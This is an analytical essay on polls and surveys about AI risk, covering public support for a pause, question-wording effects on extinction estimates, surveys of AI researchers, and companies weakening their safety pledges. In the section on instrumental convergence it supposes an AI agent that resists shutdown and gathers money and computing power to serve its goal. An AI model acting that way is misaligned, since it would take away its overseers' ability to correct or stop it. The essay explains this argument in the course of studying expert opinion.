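Between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer a halt over tighter rules or a slower pace, while about six in ten would accept a halt if the alternative were no rules at all. Campaigners for a pause can accurately quote the second figure and their opponents the first, but neither figure means much unless the alternative is stated too.

A ban on AI research in general is less popular, and more people in Public First's poll thought it a bad idea than a good one. People don't simply say yes to any regulation of AI, either. ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank, reports that 64% wanted AI companies to be legally liable and 66% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content, but only 24% supported new taxes on AI models, while 32% opposed them.

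### Polls from advocates

The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but campaigners use its polls. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who refers to "our polling" and says "we need AI legislation now".

The institute also publishes its questionnaires, so readers can check the wording, which varies in quality. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question on government testing of AI models for national security risks includes an argument from supporters and one from critics. Fifty-nine percent were in favour and 23% against. Another question, which includes no opposing argument, asks voters to agree or disagree that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Eighty-four percent agreed. A voter who doubts the risk but likes congressional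 oversight has no accurate answer, and the agree-or-disagree format also invites acquiescence bias.

The institute's question with the most lopsided result has a similar flaw. Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the guardrails option mentioned protection against bioweapons and loss of human control, and neither option mentioned a possible downside of regulation, such as slower innovation. The institute's report nevertheless says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached." When the institute did give voters both sides' arguments, support for oversight ranged from 59% to about 70%.

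Those lower figures agree well with polls from neutral organisations. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute's voters split almost the same way, with 62% preferring government-led safety standards and 24% preferring company-led ones. The institute also found 56% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's June survey.

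Neutral pollsters can get lopsided results too. Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted AI safety and security to be subject to rules. But only 54% said the government should write the rules for companies, and 53% said companies should write shared rules together, so the 97% includes people who want industry to regulate itself.

The AI Policy Institute's results conflict with neutral polls on two points. It found 55% in favour of working with other countries on shared AI safety standards, 26% against and 19% unsure. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and 51% chose coordination and 49% independence. The lack of an unsure option in the Fox result doesn't explain the difference, because leaving out the institute's unsure voters raises its figure for cooperation to 68%. More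 likely, acting independently appeals to people more than simply opposing cooperation does, especially to Republicans, six in ten of whom chose independence.

The polls also conflict on age. The institute found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. But Pew found more concern among adults under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64, and the AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more worried than people over 60. The institute polled only likely voters, and young people who vote may differ from those who don't. Still, its age figures are less trustworthy than the others because it used opt-in panels, which are least reliable for young adults, while Pew and AP-NORC used probability samples.

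The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), by the American advocacy group Demand Progress, has a plainer example of a leading question. It asks whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, then gives the examples of developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17% said no, and 20% were unsure. Since the question is only whether this *could* happen, people who think it very unlikely should also say yes, so the result is weak evidence of how much danger they expect.

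The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, introduced the subject more evenly. Its questionnaire first mentions AI's "new capacities and efficiencies in many fields" and then the concern that AI programs might cause harm unintentionally or be misused.

Polls about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, have an extra difficulty because respondents must judge something they have never seen. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. In the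 AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Someone who looks forward to superintelligence could easily agree with that, so the 82% doesn't show support for a permanent ban, and the 58% is better evidence of outright opposition.

The wording of these questions generally affects the results more than who paid for the poll. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, a higher share than the AI Policy Institute got from any question that presented both sides.

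### One in 20, or one in 15 million

Wording has a far larger effect when people estimate the probability of extinction. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of the odds of other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

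Most people have probably never settled on a probability of extinction, so they make one up using whatever cues are in the question. People tend to answer in whole numbers on a percentage scale, so their lowest answer above zero is usually 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning that it is likelier than one in ten thousand. The odds format makes tiny probabilities easy to express, but the examples may also pull answers down. A person who considers extinction less likely than a lightning strike will write something below one in a million, even if she would have given a higher number without the comparison. Because the format and the examples changed together, we can't tell from the two medians how much each contributed.

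The survey covered extinction from any cause, but the problem is the same for extinction from AI. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die), while a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. A government that used the public's estimate to help set its spending could justify an enormous programme or almost none, depending on which version of the question the pollster used.

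Reports therefore shouldn't quote a single public estimate of the probability of extinction from AI as a belief that people hold. The same goes for an individual's answer, such as the one-in-five chance of a catastrophe that Ruth, the hypothetical bookkeeper, gave. A low figure obtained with odds and examples is no more trustworthy than a high one obtained with percentages. Comparisons within one format are safer, because the format is less likely to explain why people give AI a higher percentage than pandemics, or a higher one this year than last.

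Answers to policy questions seem to depend much less on how the question is asked. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and a majority supported it every time, though the highest and lowest levels of support were 19 points apart.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking about extinction without asking for a number. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. Fifty-nine percent agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

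People could agree without being pessimistic about AI overall. In another Rethink Priorities survey, conducted before the follow-up described below, 48% leaned towards thinking AI would do more good than harm and 31% towards more harm than good. At least some people must have held two compatible views: that AI would be good on balance, and that the world should guard against the worst case.

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. In this sample, 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by theme. Some gave more than one reason, and others gave none that fitted any theme.

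| Reason for disagreeing | Share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to AI's rank among the world's problems. The statement listed AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, which invited the comparison, and many dissenters referred to those two directly. Others brought up climate change, which was not in the statement. Dissenters were not necessarily unconcerned about AI, since someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger might still support AI safety rules. Of the 31%, 23% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, or about 7% of everyone surveyed. More people may have believed this without writing it.

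The "not yet" answers assume that there will be enough warning, and enough time to act, before AI can cause extinction. Otherwise, its inability to do so today is no reason to wait. Respondents seldom stated this assumption, though some may have thought it through and concluded that it was true. Some of those who expected humans to stay in control meant that governments could and would regulate AI, which is a prediction about politics, but more of them thought AI by its nature can't do anything people haven't told it to do.

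Younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). The researchers found this by looking for differences among only a few hundred dissenters, so it needs repeating in a larger sample. As with any survey that asks for written reasons, people may also have disagreed by instinct and looked for a justification only when asked.

### Concern and salience

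These majorities don't show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, because the pollsters brought the subject up themselves. If all of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll thought AI was the country's second most important problem, after the cost of living, Gallup's open question about the most important problem would record 0% for AI. Most people can therefore be concerned about AI even when very few name it in answer to Gallup's question.

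Ratings of importance don't show how people rank AI against other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal highly, though only about half gave promoting technological innovation such a high rating. All of the goals concerned AI policy, so respondents didn't have to weigh AI against health care or prices.

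The AI Policy Institute came somewhat closer to measuring salience when it asked voters whether AI would become a more or less important political issue than it is now. Seventy-four percent said more and 15% said less, though people can predict this without caring about AI themselves. In Rethink Priorities' survey, many who disagreed with the statement put other problems ahead of AI, but the statement had prompted that comparison, so their answers don't show what people would raise on their own either.

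If few people mentioned AI in answer to Gallup's question, that would not prove indifference, because Yeager and colleagues' experiment showed that the question's wording draws few mentions of global, long-term dangers. The question is better suited to predicting what voters will demand at the next election than to measuring their long-term fears.

Even voters who care a great deal about AI may have to choose between candidates on other issues if they trust neither party to handle it. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but this gave the Democrats little advantage. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

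## Surveys of AI researchers

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to the news report *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026). The survey appears to be public only through news coverage, and the figure is hard to interpret without the questionnaire, the response rate and details of who was invited.

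The category "slowing or stopping" could combine researchers with very different views. In Quinnipiac's poll of Americans, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping. If researchers divided in the same proportions, a total of 55% would include about 21% of all respondents who wanted to stop.

A low response rate could also make a minority view look like a majority view. Suppose 10% of the invited researchers reply, and 55% of them want a slowdown, but only 45% of the rest do. The share among all invited researchers is then 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 45%, or 46%. This worry is realistic because fewer than one in six of the researchers invited to two large earlier surveys took part. Those two surveys are much better documented, but they led to opposite headlines.

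### A 5% chance of extinction, and the 3% who name it

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. The team asked for probabilities, including the chance that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

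Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of that question, one of which covered only the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two. The median was also 5% for a separate question on "extremely bad outcomes", which gave human extinction as an example.

One of the headlines that followed was Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. The 5% was the median answer, not a shared estimate. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. Their answers varied widely, and depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

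In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 researchers who had AI papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. The team kept 4,260 responses. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, putting each into up to three categories. The table gives selected results from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

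| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Keeping AI aligned with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

When a UCL survey asked AI researchers for their single greatest worry, more named hype than existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, which can't show how many of the researchers who named another worry are also concerned about extinction.

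The results of the UCL and AI Impacts surveys are compatible, even though one may seem more optimistic than the other. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of researchers told UCL that AI has more benefits than risks, while 33% said the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. In the AI Impacts survey, half put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. The same person could hold both views. For example, a computer-vision researcher might see a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that faked videos distort elections. She could tell UCL that faked videos worry her most, and still think better medicine and easier work make AI worthwhile.

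In one survey, at least half of AI researchers gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more, while in the other only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. If both surveys described the same population, at least 47% of researchers would see that much risk and still name something else as their greatest worry.

The AI Impacts data show that many respondents were both optimistic about advanced AI and afraid of disaster. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of the whole sample therefore held both views.

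Respondents in this third can reasonably call AI beneficial if they judge by the most likely outcome, since UCL's question did not specify how to weigh possible outcomes. Some philosophers would say they should reconsider, because a 5% chance of extinction might outweigh any number of medical advances if one weighs each outcome by its severity.

The 3% may also slightly undercount researchers whose main fear is an AI takeover. An answer about losing control of advanced systems could have been counted under alignment and control, which accounted for another 4%. Even if every answer in that category was about extinction, the total would be at most 7%, so extinction evidently isn't the first risk most researchers think of. In the terms used earlier for the public, AI Impacts measured belief, while UCL came closer to measuring salience.

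### Did the question produce the answer?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the AI Impacts survey by two AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven. They objected that asking people to put a probability on extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. The article also mentioned the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, which hid how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

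Grace replies in the *FAQ* that her team asked similar questions in several ways to see whether wording affected the answers, and that the medians barely changed. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. She agrees that researchers' forecasts are rough guesses, but thinks they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction and make a case for investigating the danger seriously.

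This reply answers only part of the criticism. All the versions asked for a percentage and mentioned extinction, so comparing them can't show how those features affected the answers. The percentage format is a particular concern because members of the public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds and saw examples. Some researchers may likewise have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

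But that can't easily explain the large minority who answered 10% or more, since anyone looking for a token number could have written 1%. A new survey could test the explanation by giving the odds format to a random half of the researchers. Until someone does that, the existing survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but it gives little reason to put the chance at 5% rather than 0.5%.

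### Did the worried researchers reply more often?

AI Impacts took several steps to reduce this bias. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also paid participants, which gave researchers with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them.

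The team also asked how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was again 5%, so the headline figure can't be the result of activists taking the survey in large numbers.

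This is convincing on bias, but it makes the 5% harder to treat as expert judgement. If researchers who barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the number probably doesn't come from technical knowledge or long reflection.

Non-response could also bias the results in the opposite direction if researchers who consider such questions silly refuse to take part. Grace knows of a few who did. A tiny informal poll suggested that people who stay away because of their opinions could make up about 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, since 85% didn't take part. Grace thinks this is unlikely.

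Suppose the objectors, 8.5% of the whole group, would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who did answer. The median for the whole group would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, because the middle of every hundred people would fall 41.5 places into the 91.5 who aren't objectors. On the extinction question, the 45th percentile was still 5%. A boycott would have to be much larger to change the median.

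Women were about a third less likely to take part than researchers overall, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers contacted were women, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were also under-represented, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, which makes the overall figure look slightly too low.

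The UCL survey is more exposed to these problems. O’Donovan and colleagues give its response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are right, because they count different things:

| What one counts | Number | Share of 99,516 invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Questionnaires completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The last figure is the fairest comparison with AI Impacts' 15%. UCL offered no payment, and Grace criticises the team for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. People who dislike talk of extinction might have been more likely to answer a university department that studies science and society, and people who fear extinction more likely to answer AI Impacts. There is little direct evidence for either possibility.

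The surveys also sampled different populations. UCL invited authors from any field who had posted papers in four AI-related categories, including scientists who apply AI tools and social scientists who study them, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in leading AI publications. Scientists who apply AI, such as a physicist who uses it to classify galaxies, may have had little reason to think about extinction, so including them might lower the share of respondents who name it.

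Both surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Tech Brew points out that UCL collected its responses before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Unfamiliar arguments

In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts designed to find out why they disagree about existential risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that humans may be unable to control.

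Field also asked whether respondents had heard of basic concepts in AI safety. Only 21% knew of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. Self-preservation is the standard example. A very capable AI agent whose only goal is to find cheap flights can't find them once it has been switched off. If it plans far enough ahead to notice this, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it any desire to survive. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they would help with almost any goal. Many people who fear loss of control rely on this argument, because it explains how a system with a harmless goal could become dangerous.

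The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field infers that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining these concepts. That would be good advice if unfamiliarity caused the lack of concern, but the survey can't show that it did. Experts who were already worried had more reason to read about AI safety and learn its concepts.

An expert may also dismiss the danger at an earlier step. If she thinks AI systems will remain tools without long-term goals of their own, she has no reason to ask which intermediate goals they would share, and no need of a term for the idea. She has rejected a premise of instrumental convergence without considering the idea itself. Others may know the idea but not its name, since it is simple enough that a researcher could have seen it in a film or worked it out independently.

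Researchers also don't need to know the term "instrumental convergence" to be concerned about AI. In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 57% agreed without having heard of it. They may have had other catastrophes in mind that don't depend on instrumental convergence, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon. The statement was also easy to agree with, because a person can think her colleagues should be concerned about a risk she considers remote.

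The AI Impacts result suggests that ignorance is not the main explanation, since researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability as the rest. Field's survey measured concern and knowledge of particular terms, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Learning the arguments may make people care more about a risk they already put at roughly 5%, or worried people may learn more. An experiment that taught the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers could separate these explanations. Field's survey does show that most of these experts had not considered one of the main arguments for loss of control under the name its proponents use.

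### Researchers on AI that improves itself

Interviews can show the reasons behind an answer better than questionnaires. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, which then do the next round faster. The interviewers sought a range of views among people who worked at frontier companies or had published on the subject at a leading venue.

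In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) wrote that researchers at the top AI companies worry most about automating their own jobs. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics tended to be more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

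Whether that scepticism is right depends on what limits the speed of research. If the limit is the number of skilled people with good ideas, a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher removes it, but if the limit is computing power, those copies spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Company researchers can see how much AI already speeds up their own work, which academics often can't. But company researchers also work among colleagues who expect rapid progress, and their shares gain value if investors expect it too.

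The 20 out of 25 figure shouldn't be quoted as the view of AI researchers in general, because people who have published on recursive self-improvement have already judged it worth years of study. The interviews are more useful as a record of the arguments, and they show that some people who build the systems share this worry.

### Forecasts from chosen panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the experiment with percentages and odds, recruits a standing panel instead of writing to everyone who has published a paper. Every month it asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a record of accurate forecasts how they expect AI to develop. Volunteers with an agenda are less likely to join such a panel, but its results depend on whom the institute considers an expert.

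*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings of imminent superintelligence from heads of AI laboratories. Only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panellist who seems firmly on one side of a dispute may still have given a wide range of possible outcomes.

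In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median answer among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047. The institute collected these answers in April and May 2026.

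The panel has been too cautious about near-term progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Models released soon after the survey closed showed that this was a substantial underestimate.

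A forecasting error like this matters for opinions about risk that depend on timing. An expert who is unworried because she thinks dangerous systems are decades away should worry more when progress beats her forecasts, but one who expects capable systems soon and thinks people will be able to control them has no such reason to change her mind.

In a widely quoted result from the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts gave the "slow" scenario 28%. A reader objected that the institute had probably misreported the answers to this question, and critics argued that the question's wording deserves particular attention if the answers are presented as probabilities. The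 options are also incomplete, because AI is a useful assistant even in the "slow" scenario, and a respondent who expects less than that has no scenario that fits.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts about 24 categories of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged each risk under two scenarios, according to MIT Sloan. In the scenario with pragmatic safety measures over the next five years, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% for five of the 24 categories (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat risks of that size as intolerable.

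The chance of at least one of the five catastrophes depends on how the risks are related. If they were independent, it would be more than 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the same failure would set off all of them, it could be little more than 10%. These figures can't be compared with the 5% for extinction, because the harms in the Delphi study include financial damage and authoritarian takeover, which most people would survive. The Delphi method may also make experts look more united than they are, because people who see the group's answer tend to move towards it. People who agree to spend several rounds rating AI risks probably also take them more seriously than the typical author of an AI paper.

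The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, asked 350 experts who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected the ability to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. CFR attributes the split to two views of how AI develops. Experts who think progress will keep coming from larger models and more computing power expect frontier AI to remain affordable to only a few. Those who expect new methods to make powerful models small and cheap think many will have them.

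The future price of computing affects which safety rules seem sensible. A government can inspect a handful of companies, but it would struggle to inspect thousands of developers with cheap models. Two experts who are equally afraid of catastrophe may therefore disagree about licensing AI companies because they expect different prices.

In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. The systems of 2026 are far more capable than those the members had in mind, so their views may have changed.

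### Experts and the public on the same questions

UCL copied some of its questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public so that it could compare AI researchers directly with the public.

| Answer | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks, or the two are balanced | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

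Researchers and the public differ greatly on AI's benefits but only slightly on its harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, their top three choices were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was fewer social interactions. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, but the team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the others.

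The UCL team describes another study, in which Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. The public was more often sceptical (25% against 10% of scientists) or had no clear pattern of views (46% against 29%). These figures support reading the AI Impacts and UCL surveys as compatible, because the most common view among the scientists combined high risks with high benefits.

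Pew found a similar gap in the United States when it surveyed 1,013 AI experts and the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. But O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

Researchers differ from the public in much more than knowledge, so their views don't show that people would worry less if they knew what the experts know. For example, 81% of UCL's respondents were men, and American men are twice as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. But gender explains only a little of the gap between experts and the public. If four in five Americans were men, the share expecting a positive effect in Pew's February 2026 survey would rise from 16% to about 20%,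 still far below the share among experts.

Career choice probably explains more of the gap in optimism between researchers and the public. People who think AI does more harm than good are less likely to spend years studying it, and those who change their minds may leave the field and drop out of later surveys. Researchers also earn their living from AI, and most have done well from it. Surveys of staff at the companies that build AI have the same problem to a greater degree, because the staff have a larger financial stake. The researchers' optimism may still be correct, but the gap is weak evidence that better information would make the public more optimistic.

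## What companies say and what they do

A company has no single attitude toward AI safety. Its employees disagree, its lawyers write the warnings in its financial filings, and its managers decide whether to delay a product. At the frontier companies, these people's words and actions often conflict.

### What people inside say

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. In August 2026 the company asked its employees and US adults mostly the same questions, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers. One result in the table, the average share of working time, comes from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

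| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | over 50% | 5% of workers |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| A task takes me a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

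The 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, while the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in panel. Adults could also answer that they didn't know, and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these answers from the percentages. Including them would lower the adults' 39% to between 31% and 34%, so excluding them did not create the gap.

Adults and staff largely agree on what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The groups disagree about how good AI will become and how much time it saves. The researchers used an economic model to calculate the growth in US output that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for staff. At those annual rates, output would double in about 13 years and in less than four and a half years, respectively.

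Anthropic's employees may be right, because they use the newest models all day. But few people who expected AI to stall would have taken a job there.

The questions covered AI's abilities and economic effects, not its dangers, so the 91% doesn't measure alarm. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be looking forward to it, but can't be reassured by the idea that very capable systems are decades away.

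Some AI company employees have publicly estimated a high risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Those figures are at least twice the median in the AI Impacts survey, but people who fear catastrophe are more likely to go into alignment research and to give an estimate in public.

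A larger group of employees signed a milder statement in July 2026, when 1,134 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Because company leaders had signed, signing carried little risk for employees, and some may have found it awkward not to. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many people refused or never saw the letter, and Google alone has well over 100,000 employees. The letter is good evidence that wanting a way to slow AI is respectable among staff, but it doesn't show that most of them want one.

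Employees may also keep their views to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity, the company shares that many technology workers receive as part of their pay. Seventy-two percent said they would support a pause on AI capability.

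The 82% figure is weaker than it looks. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would include an engineer who kept quiet about a chatbot's bad arithmetic. "AI workers" could also include people far from any frontier company, and the agency published the survey on its own blog, so it had an interest in a striking result. The reasons for silence are more believable, because employees with unvested shares do have money to lose by annoying their employer. But employees can keep quiet about more than one kind of opinion. Nearly a quarter of the same workers thought their company overstated what its AI could do, which is also awkward to say at work.

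Executives at firms that use AI but don't develop it have other worries. *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, reports on the firm's early 2026 survey of 820 decision makers. Of these, 53% cited privacy and security as top barriers to adopting AI, and 43% struggled to measure its business value. Futurum sells advice about such problems, so it has an interest in the subject.

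Surveys that ask companies about barriers to adopting AI measure the risks a firm can reduce or expects to be blamed for. They are weak evidence of what executives think AI will do to the world. A hospital that decides against buying a chatbot protects its patients' records but hardly changes the chance of AI escaping human control, so even an executive who feared that AI would cause human extinction would have good reason to answer "privacy".

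### Promises and filings

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous models. Typically, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that ability. It then sets a threshold and lists the protections it must have before developing or releasing a model that crosses the threshold. The most demanding promise a company can make is to stop if those protections aren't ready.

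Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approach a safety limit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), voluntary safety commitments have begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

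Outsiders can't easily tell when the remaining promises would bind the companies. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so it could still release a model that crosses one.

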